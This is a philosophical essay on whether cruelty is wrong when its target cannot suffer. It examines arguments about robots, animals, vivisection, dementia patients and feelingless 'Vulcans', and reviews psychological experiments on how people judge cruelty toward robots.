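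The second premise applies to many things besides robots. Flattery mentions having more than a couple of drinks and working in stressful jobs such as policing. He replies that this does not rule out protecting at least the robots that most resemble people or animals, and he leaves open how much of morality the law should enforce. Because the premise is so broad, it also limits how strongly one can condemn the man with the machine. Beating it may be no worse than drinking a third glass of wine if it is wrong only because it slightly raises the chance that he will hit someone.

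Flattery questions why anyone should make these robots in the first place. If robots that seem sentient are a danger to people, not building them would be safer than building them and then outlawing hitting them. He proposes that designers make robots seem as little sentient as possible unless there is a stronger reason to do otherwise, as there might be for some health care robots. Kant had no such option with dogs, because animals already exist.

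### What the act expresses

Sparrow thinks it unwise to rest the case on habits. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether violent films and games make people violent, and each side has stopped listening to the other. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, looks for an explanation that would hold even if the agent's later behaviour never changed. He describes three scenarios:

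- A robot dog looks much like a real one and can flinch, cower and cry out. A man beats it in a growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. He owns the robot and bought it for this purpose.
- A man has a white robot butler and a black one. He is polite and gentle with the white one, but he swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously.
- Your former partner builds a realistic robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. You never find out.

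Sparrow expects many people to think something is wrong in each case. One might say that the replica case is wrong because it would upset you so much. He answers that it is hard to see why you would be so upset unless you already thought it was wrong.

The robot dog is the clearest test of the three because nobody has an obvious complaint about it. The man with the butlers shows contempt for a race of real people, and the replica represents a particular real person, so in those cases someone other than the agent might have grounds for complaint.

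Sparrow's explanation comes from virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle in which people judge an act by what sort of person would do it. Vices consist partly of feelings and fantasies, so a person can show one without hurting anybody. In Sparrow's view, "only a cruel person would take pleasure in 'torturing' a robot", and this is enough to make the act vicious. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, combine this view with something close to Kant's argument. They hold that mistreating a robot both reveals a defect of character and worsens that defect, even if the person knows that the robot is only a tool.

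A virtue ethicist can argue that the beating is itself wrong, and doesn't only reveal something bad, because a motive is part of an act. An X-ray that reveals a broken leg isn't bad, because the fracture isn't part of the X-ray. But giving someone a present in order to humiliate him is a different and worse act than giving him the same present out of affection. Likewise, if the man beats the machine because he relishes the thought of its agony, his relish is part of what he is doing.

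### Why kindness to a robot might not count

Sparrow sees nothing to admire in someone patting his robot dog every day, taking it for walks and speaking to it in a kind voice. He thinks people can show real vices in how they treat robots, but not real virtues. He had not tested how many people agree with him, though in his experience conference audiences mostly did. Researchers tested this in 2026.

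He offers two explanations for why a person can be cruel to a robot but not kind to it. One is that failure matters less to vice than to virtue. A bungled attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but if someone's attempt to help is hopeless enough, people begin to doubt that he really wanted to help. The other is Aristotle's claim that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes an understanding of how the world works. A kind person aims to make someone's life go better, and anyone with practical wisdom knows that patting a robot does not do this. Vice requires no such understanding, so a person can be cruel to something that cannot suffer.

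Sparrow allows some exceptions. Someone who winces when he sees a robot dog kicked may be showing concern for real dogs. If someone reasonably mistakes the robot for a real dog, his kindness to it may be genuine.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that if virtue requires knowledge, vice should too. To do wrong deliberately, a person has to know what he is doing and what he is doing it to. Coeckelbergh also argues that people can learn kindness by practising on robots, as pilots learn to fly in a simulator.

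The simulator example does not really count against Sparrow. He accepts that someone might become kind by practicing with a robot, and denies only that the practice is itself kindness, just as training in a simulator is not flying. Coeckelbergh's other objection is harder to answer. Virtue ethics was attractive here because it let people judge the agent without asking what robots are like. But Sparrow now says that kindness to a robot isn't real kindness *because* the robot feels nothing, so he needs to explain why that lack of feeling matters to kindness and not to cruelty.

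His comparison with attempted murder is meant to explain this, and it works if the man believes his victim is alive. Someone who fires at a dummy in a bed, thinking it is his sleeping enemy, has tried to kill his enemy. The man with the machine knows it feels nothing, so he hasn't tried to hurt anyone and is more like someone who knowingly stabs a pillow.

He still enjoys a *representation* of cruelty, but so do people who watch horror films. Sparrow accepts that someone who enjoys poring over accounts of rape and murder may be vicious. To avoid condemning everyone who likes murder mysteries, he would need to ask what exactly the person enjoys. Most readers enjoy the puzzle or the suspense, and would probably enjoy it as much if the victim died painlessly. The man with the machine enjoys the agony he imagines and would lose interest without it, and if the beating shows that he has a vice,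 it is for this reason.

### Whether delight in suffering is bad in itself

Someone could agree that the man's enjoyment is what makes the beating objectionable and still ask why such enjoyment is bad if it never leads to harm. Smart, who defends utilitarianism against Williams in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, says that harmless enjoyment of this kind isn't bad. He imagines a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible torment, and is delighted. Smart prefers this universe to one that contains nobody at all, and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but is miserable about it, because the deluded sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to harm.

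Smart admits that it is hard not to be disgusted by the sadist, but he thinks this disgust is learned. If people had received an electric shock every time they tasted cheese as children, they would find cheese disgusting, though there would be nothing wrong with the cheese. In the real world sadists do a great deal of harm, so people have learned to find sadism repulsive, even in hypothetical cases where it is harmless. Fletcher (2008), in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, likewise defends the value of at least some malicious pleasures.

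Moore had already taken the opposite view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought we can find out whether something is good or bad in itself by imagining it existing alone, so that its effects don't distract us. He judged cruelty, considered this way, to be a great evil. He anticipated the objection that this judgment is really about the victim's pain. He replied that if two people contemplate the same amount of pain and one enjoys it more, that person's state is worse, and the pain can't explain the difference because it is the same in both cases. He also thought cruelty is just as odious in itself when the pain is purely imaginary.

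This is the reverse of Bentham's view, since for Moore the torturer's extra enjoyment makes the torture worse.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka built a general theory around the same idea in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). He holds that if something is bad, loving it for its own sake is also bad, and hating it for its own sake is good. Pain is bad, so it is bad to delight in someone's pain and good to be distressed by it. Hurka also counts some forms of indifference as vices, including indifference to another person's pain. But he adds that an attitude is always less good or bad than its object, so a torturer's delight in his victim's agony is a smaller evil than the agony itself.

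Smart's explanation of the disgust is plausible, but it does not show that the disgust is mistaken. People could have learned to approve of pleasure in the same way, because pleasant things such as food and warmth are usually good for them, yet Smart does not conclude from this that pleasure has no value. If he can trust his conviction that the sadist's happiness is good, it seems fair for Moore to trust his own conviction that the sadist's delight is evil. Smart's sadist is also alone in the universe, and people have little practice at judging such an unusual case.

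Even if Moore is right, the man with the machine isn't necessarily doing something wrong. Calling a state of mind bad means that the world would be better without it. Envy is probably bad in this sense, but someone who feels a pang of envy at a friend's wedding hasn't done anything wrong. The man, however, seeks out the experience and arranges it for himself. If it is wrong to produce something bad for no good reason, then he does wrong, though on Hurka's view perhaps not very seriously. Unlike Smart's sadist, he also knows that the torment he enjoys is make-believe, and taking pleasure in torment seems worse when one believes it is real.

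### How the three versions judge the cases

| Case | Cruelty harms the agent's character | The act expresses a vice | Delight in suffering is bad in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The torturer | Wrong. If the victim is human, Kant would add that he violates a duty to the victim | Wrong, as a clear expression of cruelty | Bad twice over, because of the pain and because of the delight |
| The farmer | Wrong if the work dulls his sympathy | Wrong if it shows callousness, but he is less vicious than the torturer | No bad delight, though his indifference may be bad |
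| The man with the machine | Wrong only if it hardens him | Wrong, according to Sparrow | Bad, if enjoying make-believe pain counts |
| The vivisector | Wrong if he has to suppress his pity | Depends on whether his ignorance is itself a fault | Nothing bad in his attitude, since he believes that there is no pain |

The farmer is a problem for all three versions of this view. Suppose he automates his sheds so that he never sees or hears an animal. His sympathy is safe because nothing arouses it, so Kant's argument gives him less reason to worry than it gives a farmer who walks through the sheds every morning, even though the animals suffer just as much. On the other two versions, he is careless but not monstrous, whether he keeps ten animals or ten thousand.

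If the vivisector felt pity, he would have to suppress it. On Flattery's account, believing that the dog is a machine would not spare him this, because its cries sound the same whether or not he believes it. If he feels no pity, Kant's argument does not obviously apply to him.

Sparrow and Coeckelbergh would probably disagree about whether the vivisector shows a vice. Sparrow says that neglecting the moral reality of one's victims may sometimes be characteristic of vice. The vivisectors who laughed at people who pitied the dogs look like an example, since their belief was convenient for them. Coeckelbergh thinks that someone who does not know he is doing wrong probably isn't vicious. Both could be right about different vivisectors. It is hard to find anything vicious in a man who has honestly examined the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion, though the dog suffers just as much.

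### Whether these views put the wrong in the wrong place

The main objection to all three versions is that the dog is the one wronged. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* quotes Arthur Schopenhauer, who wrote in the nineteenth century that genuine morality is outraged by the idea that animals are mere things for people to use as means. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* argues that, apart from the effect on the agent's habits, Kant would have to treat beheading a kitten as no worse than beheading a teddy bear. In both cases, the person wronged would be whoever was fond of the kitten or the bear.

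Cruelty's effect on the agent's habits explains less of why it is wrong than it might seem to. If the trouble with vivisection is that the dog's cries harden the man who hears them, he could solve it by cutting the dog's vocal cords first, but this would in fact injure the dog further.

These views also seem to give people the wrong reason for being kind. Someone who is about to kick a dog might stop because he remembers that kicking dogs is bad for his character. He has done the right thing, but a kind person would have been thinking about the dog. Kant's defenders can reply that a good person need not have in mind the explanation of why an act is wrong. They can add that nobody strengthens his sympathy by thinking about himself, so Kant's own argument is a reason to attend to the dog. But then Kant is advising people to treat the dog's pain as if it mattered in itself, even though his view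 is that it doesn't.

The best reply is that an act can be wrong in two ways at once. A drunk driver who gets home safely has acted recklessly but wronged nobody in particular. If he hits a pedestrian, he has been just as reckless and has also wronged the pedestrian. Likewise, someone who tortures a dog for pleasure may both wrong the dog and act viciously. Flattery makes a similar point about people whose lack of empathy leads them to abuse both animals and human beings. There is reason to stop them from abusing animals both because it harms the animals and because it probably entrenches the trait that makes them dangerous to people.

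Sparrow, Moore and Hurka can accept this reply, because none of them needs to deny that the dog's pain matters. Hurka's theory explains why delight in pain is bad by starting from the badness of pain. Kant cannot accept the reply for animals unless he drops the claim that people have duties only to people. He already accepts it for human victims, since on his view someone who tortures a prisoner violates a duty to the prisoner, whatever the act does to the torturer's character.

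But the reply also means that the agent's character cannot fully explain why cruelty is wrong. The honest vivisector has no cruel motive, and what he does to the dog is still terrible. The agent's character may explain why torturing a dog for fun seems worse than hurting it as much through carelessness. It may also explain what is wrong with beating the machine, but there it is the only explanation, and the case against beating the machine is much weaker than the case against torturing a dog.

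The replica of the former partner does not fit easily under either heading. You never find out about it, so it causes you no suffering. It reflects badly on your former partner, but if you did find out, you would probably say that he had done something to *you*, not just that he had a bad character.

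## The view that a victim can be wronged without feeling anything

Anyone who would say that the former partner did something to *you* by assaulting the replica already believes that one person can wrong another without the victim feeling anything. Some philosophers think this happens often. The view is easiest to defend when the victim can suffer but never finds out what happened. Others go further and say that a being could have claims on us even if it could never feel pleasure or pain.

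### Wrongs that the victim never discovers

Nagel thinks everyone has a reason to want pain to stop, but he also thinks other things can be bad for a person. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) describes a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him, but are polite to his face. Nagel thinks the man has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. The natural explanation for why people suffer when they learn they have been betrayed is that betrayal is bad for them. If it were bad only because learning of it makes them suffer, it would be hard to explain why they suffer.

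Nagel's second example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He doesn't mind his condition, and a custodian satisfies the few desires he still has. Most people would still think something terrible had happened to him. Yet a real infant in the same state of mind isn't unfortunate, so the man's misfortune can't lie in his state of mind alone. Nagel says it lies in the contrast between his condition and the life he would otherwise have had.

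The legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute make a similar argument in *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000). They imagine that a man rapes an unconscious woman without injuring her. She never learns of it, he tells nobody, and as he leaves the house he is hit and killed by a bus that would have killed him anyway. Gardner later explained that they had designed the case to leave no trauma behind. (Real assaults on unconscious people are very different, and Heyes, who studies their effects on victims, writes that they can make restful sleep impossible.) The imagined rape makes nobody's life worse, but Gardner and Shute think it is still plainly wrong.

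They don't rely only on the reader's reaction to this strange case. Their argument starts with victims who do know what happened:

1. These victims often feel humiliated or violated, and it is reasonable for them to feel this way.
2. Such a feeling is reasonable only if something about the act gives the victim a reason for it.
3. The feeling can't be its own reason.
4. So the act was wrong before the victim felt anything, and it would still have been wrong if she had never found out.

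Similarly, it is reasonable to fear a dangerous dog, but the fear doesn't make the dog dangerous. Gardner and Shute accept that a victim's distress can make a rape much worse. But they say rape is wrong because the rapist uses a person as if she were a thing, not because of the distress.

*Rethinking the wrong of rape* (2021) objects that this argument relies on an outdated idea of trauma. Some of a victim's responses come from her nervous system reacting to a threat and involve no judgement about what happened. It makes little sense to ask whether such a response is reasonable, so the argument's first step doesn't apply to it. This is a good objection to treating all trauma as a judgement. But victims also feel resentment, which does involve a judgement, and the argument can start from that.

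The argument supports Gardner and Shute's conclusion better than it supports Nagel's. In an example from Carruthers's *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), a woman leaves Earth for good on a spaceship with no radio, for reasons that have nothing to do with her children. Soon afterwards the children die in a fire. If she knew, she would have good reason to be devastated, but because of what had happened to *them*. Carruthers thinks that nothing bad has happened to her. So even if someone would reasonably be upset by an event, that doesn't show that it made their own life worse. The betrayed man would be upset about how his friends had treated him, which suggests that they wronged him, whether or not they also harmed him. Carruthers denies that a wife's undiscovered affair harms her husband, but still calls it wrong and a breach of trust.

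### Whether these cases depend on suffering after all

Some philosophers think that all harm consists of pain. *Morality and the Human Condition, #26* (2020) attributes this view to Nagel's critic Suits, who counts as harm only pain that someone suffers or will suffer. A philosopher who agrees with him has to explain why undiscovered wrongs seem so bad.

One explanation is that they might have been discovered. The friends could have been overheard, and readers may find it hard to imagine a secret that is certain to stay secret. Carruthers suggests this about the affair, although he doubts that exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm if nothing comes of it. A defender of the suffering view can add that taking the risk was wrong at the time, just as driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. But then the rapist in Gardner and Shute's example could have made his act less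 and less wrong by taking more precautions against discovery, which is very hard to believe.

An appeal to rules is more promising. Rules against rape and betrayal prevent an enormous amount of suffering, and they would prevent less if people made exceptions whenever they expected to keep the act secret. Gardner and Shute explain another harmless wrong in roughly this way. An estate agent lets himself into a client's house, takes some old clothes from the attic and gives them to a charity shop. The owner had forgotten the clothes, had no use for them and never notices that they are gone. The agent still violates the owner's rights, because people generally benefit from a system in which owners decide what happens to their property.

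Gardner and Shute refuse to explain rape as a violation of property rights because they think this concedes far too much to the rapist. Property is there for somebody to use, so the only question is who may use it. If the same were true of a woman's body, the rapist could at least argue that he was using something she wasn't using at the time.

A defender of rules can agree that the woman was wronged without treating her body as property, though. He can say that people have rights over their own bodies, that the rapist violated hers, and that people have such rights because life without them would be full of misery and fear. If she found out, she probably wouldn't complain that the man had broken a rule that usually prevents distress. But people can know that they have a right and still be mistaken about why they have it. Cases like these don't settle the matter, because the victims live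 among people who can suffer. Beings who couldn't suffer at all would be a better test, since no rule could be justified by the suffering it spared them.

### Carers who mock a patient with dementia

Suppose a retired Latin teacher has advanced dementia. Two carers in her nursing home put a paper crown on her head, ask her to conjugate verbs, and laugh at her answers. She likes the company and smiles back. They look after her well in every other way, and nobody else finds out. The example is plausible. MercatorNet's *Are people with advanced dementia still persons?* reports that an Australian royal commission heard of care-home staff who subjected residents to sustained ridicule.

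Real carers could seldom be sure that she didn't understand. *The Value Given and Presupposed in Person-Centred Dementia Care* cites evidence that even people with severe dementia keep social and cognitive skills that the standard tests miss. Her smile doesn't prove much either. Karlawish, in *How do persons with dementia suffer*, points out that a patient who can no longer speak can't tell anyone that he isn't suffering or embarrassed. This uncertainty is reason enough for the carers to stop. But suppose she really doesn't understand, and they know it.

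On most of the earlier definitions, the carers are not being cruel. Regan's definition requires suffering that they enjoy or ignore. Statman's requires delight in inflicting suffering, and these carers might stop at once, ashamed, if she began to cry. Hallie's account fits better because it emphasizes dignity, but he also describes cruelty as hurting someone, and it is unclear whether they have hurt her. Many people would call them cruel anyway, which is some evidence that the ordinary word covers humiliating someone, even a victim who can't feel humiliated, as well as causing suffering.

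The carers' mockery is wrong whether or not it is cruel. Suppose her son finds a recording of it after her death. He is furious on her behalf, and he would be baffled by the claim that the mockery was wrong only because the recording upset him. If his anger is reasonable, it must be about something the carers had already done to her. They treat her as a person whose humiliation doesn't count, so Gardner and Shute's own account of what is wrong with rape, which is about treating a person as a thing, doesn't quite fit here. The joke depends on her being a person, and putting the crown on a coat stand wouldn't be funny.

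People who mock a woman with severe dementia may wrong the woman she used to be, who would have hated it. Nagel similarly holds that someone who breaks a deathbed promise injures the dead man. Alternatively, they may wrong her as she is now. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Defending the Dignity of Those with Dementia* argues that a person with dementia is still the kind of creature that is rational and free, and so has lost none of her dignity. Someone with an equally severe disability from birth has never had any opinions about being mocked. Mocking him seems just as bad, so the wishes of a former self can't be the whole explanation. But the appeal to dignity doesn't explain why belonging to a rational kind matters so much, and it leaves open whether dogs can be wronged in the same way.

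### Vulcans

The Latin teacher can still enjoy her lunch and feel pain. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers considers beings that could never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*, though his are more extreme. They consciously see, think and act, and they pursue goals, such as advancing science or helping their families, because they judge those goals to be important.

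Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a being with no feelings, to save an hour on a journey. He also thinks you shouldn't kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human being. To people who don't share these reactions, he points to human beings whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is odd that removing the last trace of feeling should make a huge difference. If they matter much less, then calm people must matter less than passionate ones, which Chalmers also finds monstrous. His opponents can reply that things can matter to someone with even faint feelings, so the boundary between faint feeling and none is real. But they then have to explain why a being that feels only faint pleasure should count in full.

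The philosopher Declan Smithies argued in 2025 that only beings capable of pleasure or displeasure have moral status. Chalmers's paper is largely a reply to him. Smithies suggests that Vulcans seem to matter only as a forest does, because of what they do for others. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad even if nobody else were affected.

Smithies also doubts that a Vulcan has any reason to pursue its goals. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear the news or the music, and turning on the radios gives him no pleasure. It is hard to see why anyone should help him. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan is unlike this man because it believes that science is worth advancing. Smithies says that such a belief gives the Vulcan no reasons beyond those that support the belief. If a Vulcan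 is trying to cure a painful disease, those reasons might come from the patients' pain, and someone who sabotaged the work would wrong the patients.

The harder case is a Vulcan who studies prime numbers in a world of only Vulcans. Smithies would have to say it makes no difference to the Vulcan whether it succeeds. Anyone who thinks understanding is worth having even if nobody enjoys it will disagree. The disagreement about Vulcans therefore depends on an older one about whether anything except feeling is good in itself, and the example probably won't change many minds about that.

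*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) takes a middle position, suggesting that nothing in a Vulcan's life may be good or bad for it, but that this lack might itself be bad for the Vulcan, so we would have strong reason to give it feelings if we could. This explains how a being could matter even if its life contained nothing of value, but it doesn't so easily explain why it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan if nobody could ever give it feelings.

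Chalmers is inclined to think that a being needs some kind of consciousness to have moral status. But if a Vulcan matters because it thinks and has goals, then a being that did these things without any consciousness might matter too. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, argues that trying to explain why Vulcans matter leads towards this possibility. Chalmers answers that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, though he admits that this is speculative. When he imagines having to kill either one conscious chicken or a planet of unconscious humanoids, he says that he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong.

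### Desires that nobody feels

Carruthers, a philosopher of mind, thinks that even ordinary pain is bad mainly because the sufferer wants it to stop. Patients on some kinds of morphine say that the pain feels just as it did before but no longer bothers them. Carruthers infers that they had been harmed by wanting to be rid of the sensation while it continued, rather than by the sensation itself. Another possibility is that the drug removed a felt awfulness that used to accompany the sensation, and that awfulness is what most people mean by suffering.

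To separate desire from feeling, Carruthers imagines a man called Phenumb. He has ordinary experiences, including pains, but feels nothing when he gets what he wants or fails to get it. If a project he has worked on for years collapses, he knows it has failed and believes something valuable has been lost, but he feels no disappointment. Carruthers thinks we should sympathise with him, and help him if he asks, although this will give him no satisfaction.

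This is persuasive about Phenumb, who is conscious and can say what he cares about. Carruthers then claims that consciousness makes no difference. Phenumb's problem, on his account, is that he wants something and knows he hasn't got it, and an animal could be in the same position without being conscious of anything. His example, in *Suffering without Subjectivity* (2004), is an animal that wants to drink and believes that it isn't drinking. The example matters to his argument because he works from the assumption that dogs and most other animals have no conscious experiences. He had once tentatively argued that, if so, sympathy for them would be misplaced.

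Most people will find it hard to pity an animal while really believing that it feels nothing. Carruthers's explanation is that we imagine another creature's frustration by imagining how it feels, so when it feels nothing we have nothing to imagine. The difficulty may then come from a limit of our imagination, and not from the animal's being undeserving of sympathy. But his opponents can explain it just as well by saying that an animal without feelings has nothing to be pitied for.

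Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics without sentience*, tries to undermine this confidence in feeling. By sentience he means the capacity for any conscious experience. He assumes the mind is entirely physical and argues that, if so, consciousness either doesn't exist or is very different from how it seems to the person who has it. People are sure that pain is bad because its badness seems obvious when they attend to their own pain. Kammerer thinks that if introspection misleads people about the nature of consciousness, they shouldn't rely on it to judge the value of consciousness either. He adds that there may be no definite fact about which creatures are conscious, which would make consciousness a poor test of who matters.

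People can be wrong about what something is and right about its value. For example, they knew that water was good for the thirsty when they still thought it was an element. Kammerer anticipates a reply like this, and says that his opponents would have to show why introspection should be reliable about value when it is unreliable about so much else. The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended the importance of sentience against Kammerer, who stands by his argument in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

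Kammerer proposes to base ethics on something like desire instead. An animal's pain would be bad because the animal wants it to stop. Desires range from the simplest attraction or avoidance to a person's lasting devotion to something, and he thinks the more sophisticated kinds matter more. He doesn't want to draw a new line between the beings that count and those that don't. Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, likewise argues that mental states without any feeling can account for much of a creature's moral standing.

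However, unsatisfied desires may seem important largely because they feel unpleasant, as hunger and longing do. If Kammerer is right that we shouldn't trust our impression that pain is bad, it is unclear why we should trust the same impression about unsatisfied desires. He accepts that giving up sentience as a basis for moral concern would remove one of the main reasons people have for caring about animals, and he doesn't claim to have fully replaced it.

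### How far such claims extend

If Carruthers and Kammerer are right, the vivisector can't excuse himself by saying that the dog feels nothing. He would also have to deny that a dog straining against the nails wants to get away. The farmer would owe something to a sow that wants to turn round in her stall and can't, regardless of how it feels to her. The torturer's victim would have a complaint about being treated with contempt as well as about the pain.

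Whether the man wrongs the machine depends on whether it wants anything. A doll has no desires or goals, and none of these writers gives a reason to think it has dignity, so it has no claim against someone who smashes it. Nagel says something similar about a corpse, which can be damaged as furniture can but isn't a suitable object of pity, although the man who died is.

A machine that plans its movements and tries to avoid being hit is harder to classify. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that if a thin kind of desire is enough for moral standing, without any capacity for consciousness, some existing AI systems may have moral standing. On some views, even bacteria value things in a rudimentary way. Kammerer can say that such simple desires count for very little. But if a chess program wants to win in this thin sense, switching it off mid-game would still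 wrong it at least slightly, which might seem a reason to require more than such desires. Requiring sentience wouldn't guarantee that only a few kinds of beings can be wronged, however. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) observes that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that insects are sentient and that AI systems soon might be.

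If your former partner chooses to make a doll that looks like you and acts out his contempt for you on it, you are in the position of Nagel's betrayed man, whose friends ridicule him where he can't hear. The doll itself has no more of a claim than any other doll if it wants nothing.

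## What experiments show about cruelty that hurts no one

The case against the man who beats his machine depends partly on how people react to him. Sparrow expects readers to feel that something is wrong, and Smart expects them to feel disgust, which he then tries to explain away. Kant's argument depends instead on whether the beatings make the man more dangerous to people. Psychologists have studied both the reactions and the danger. Their experiments can show whether people react as philosophers expect, what they are reacting to, and how much danger there is. They can't show whether the man acts wrongly, since most people could be mistaken about that.

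### Whether people admire kindness to robots

Sparrow thinks people condemn cruelty to robots without admiring kindness to them. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran what they describe as the first experiment on this. They prepared 40 short stories about people dealing with robots, at ten levels of moral permissibility. In one of the worst, a man rapes a humanoid robot that cries and resists. In one from the middle, a man wonders whether to trust a robot's weather forecast and takes an umbrella just in case. In one of the best, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

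The researchers assigned each of 146 adults in the United States to one level and had them read the four stories at that level. Participants rated the virtues of the person in each story from 1 to 10, and then rated how permissible the behaviour was. Average virtue ratings were mostly between 2 and 4 for the worst stories and between about 7 and 9 for the best, so they were about equally far from the midpoint. If Sparrow is right, ratings should instead fall steeply as behaviour gets crueller but rise only a little as it gets kinder. The curve that best fitted the actual ratings was a cubic, which the researchers describe as symmetrical. They conclude that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

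This is weak evidence against Sparrow. The researchers measured permissibility with three questions, and people who gave a high answer to one often didn't give a high answer to the others. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of such agreement, was 0.288, and researchers normally want at least 0.7. This may be because the questions began with "how" but the answer scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ratings this noisy make it hard to tell the true curve's shape.

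The cubic fit also doesn't show that people treat cruelty and kindness alike, because a cubic curve is symmetrical about its own central point, which need not be the point where behaviour is morally neutral. A better reason to doubt Sparrow is that a quadratic curve, which can bend in the way he predicts, fitted the ratings hardly any better than a straight line. For courage, the straight line explained 48.9 per cent of the variation in the ratings and the quadratic explained 49.2 per cent.

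The stories are a more serious problem, because in many of them the behaviour also affects people. One character removes a safety limit from an industrial robot, which then injures a worker, and another spends decades on research that makes robots last longer and gives the results away. Participants who blamed the first and praised the second may have been thinking about the people involved. Other stories describe robots that cry or express gratitude, and don't rule out that these robots have feelings. Someone who thinks a robot might be grateful has no reason to regard kindness to it as empty, and Sparrow would not expect them to.

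None of the stories is about someone patting a robot dog, which was Sparrow's own example. A better test would compare how much credit people give someone for patting a real dog and for patting a robot that plainly feels nothing. If people gave credit for patting the robot, Sparrow could no longer rely on the agreement of his conference audiences, though he could still argue that these people misunderstand kindness.

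### Judging the act and judging the person

People who say it is wrong to beat a machine may mean that doing so reveals a flaw in the person's character. *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, 2011) showed that people judge acts and characters separately. The researchers asked 68 students to compare two men who had each learned that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One man beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat.

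On average, the students thought beating the woman was the more immoral act, but the man who beat the cat had the worse character. For example, they thought he was more sadistic and less likely to have normal human feelings. Compared with how they judged the other man, 52 of the 68 students were harsher on his character than on his act, and 14 leaned the opposite way, according to the study's supplementary materials.

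The students may simply have found it easier to separate act from character with the two men side by side. So the researchers asked 273 adults about only one of the men, and about either what he did or what he was like, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results were similar:

| | Beat his girlfriend | Beat her cat |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 80 | 73 |
| How bad his character was | 51 | 61 |

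Neither difference is large. Still, one of the questions about character was how cruel the man was, so people seem able to judge one man crueller than another while judging what he did less wrong. This fits Statman's claim that a person's acts are an unreliable guide to whether he is cruel.

It is less clear why the man who beat the cat seemed worse. The students thought that beating a cat was rarer than beating a girlfriend, and rare behaviour can seem especially revealing, but those who thought it rarest judged his character no more harshly. Provocation may matter more. The girlfriend had been unfaithful, which doesn't excuse hitting her but does explain the rage, while the cat had done nothing. Participants may have been reacting to a man who takes out his anger on an innocent creature, and they might have thought just as badly of him if he had hit his girlfriend's little brother.

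A cat can also suffer, so neither of these studies is about victimless cruelty. A third study, by Tannenbaum and colleagues, didn't involve violence. Participants compared two candidates for chief executive, and in one version the cheaper candidate wanted a marble table with his own face carved into it. In that version, participants tended to prefer the more expensive candidate, because they thought the request revealed the other's character. The table would cost the company little, but a man who asks for one may go on to waste much larger sums.

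People could have the same kind of reason to be wary of the man who beats the machine. Parents who knew about the beatings would be sensible not to hire him as a babysitter, even if the beatings were harmless. But they would be judging what he might do to a child, and their wariness wouldn't show that he wrongs anyone by beating a machine.

### Whether people imagine a victim

Perhaps people condemn victimless cruelty because they don't fully believe that it is victimless. Psychologists have known since the 1990s that many people condemn apparently harmless acts, such as having sex with a dead chicken, and then struggle to explain why. Gray, Schein and Ward (2014), in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, argue that these acts seem harmful to the people who condemn them. In their view, people understand wrongdoing as one party hurting another, so they imagine a victim when there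 isn't one. Their participants tended to see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, and saw them more readily when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they weren't inventing the victims afterwards to defend their judgments.

Critics reply that the theory is hard to refute because Gray and his colleagues count so many things as harm, including damage to groups and institutions. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, doubt that a template of one party hurting another can explain all of psychologists' recent findings on moral judgement.

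The effect on people's view of the victim is easier to test. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, found that people attribute more of a mind to something after reading that someone has deliberately harmed it. In one of the stories they used, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, a scientist stabs a robot called George with a scalpel. In another, a nurse deliberately unplugs the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Participants who read about the harm thought the victim more capable of pain, hunger, self-control and planning, even though stabbing a robot provides no evidence that it can plan.

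The opposite happened when the victim clearly had a mind. Some participants read that a woman's boss had abused her, and others read that he had treated her normally. Those who read about the abuse thought she had *less* of a mind and less capacity for pain.

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot experiment twice. People again thought the robot more capable of pain if someone had harmed it. Whether the robot could recognise and imitate emotions made no detectable difference. Harm led people to see more of a mind in the robot overall by making it seem more capable of pain, but it also had a direct effect in the opposite direction.

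Given these findings, someone who watches the man beat his machine and begins to feel that it must be suffering shouldn't treat that feeling as a sign that the machine is sentient. The feeling may come from the beating and not from anything about the machine.

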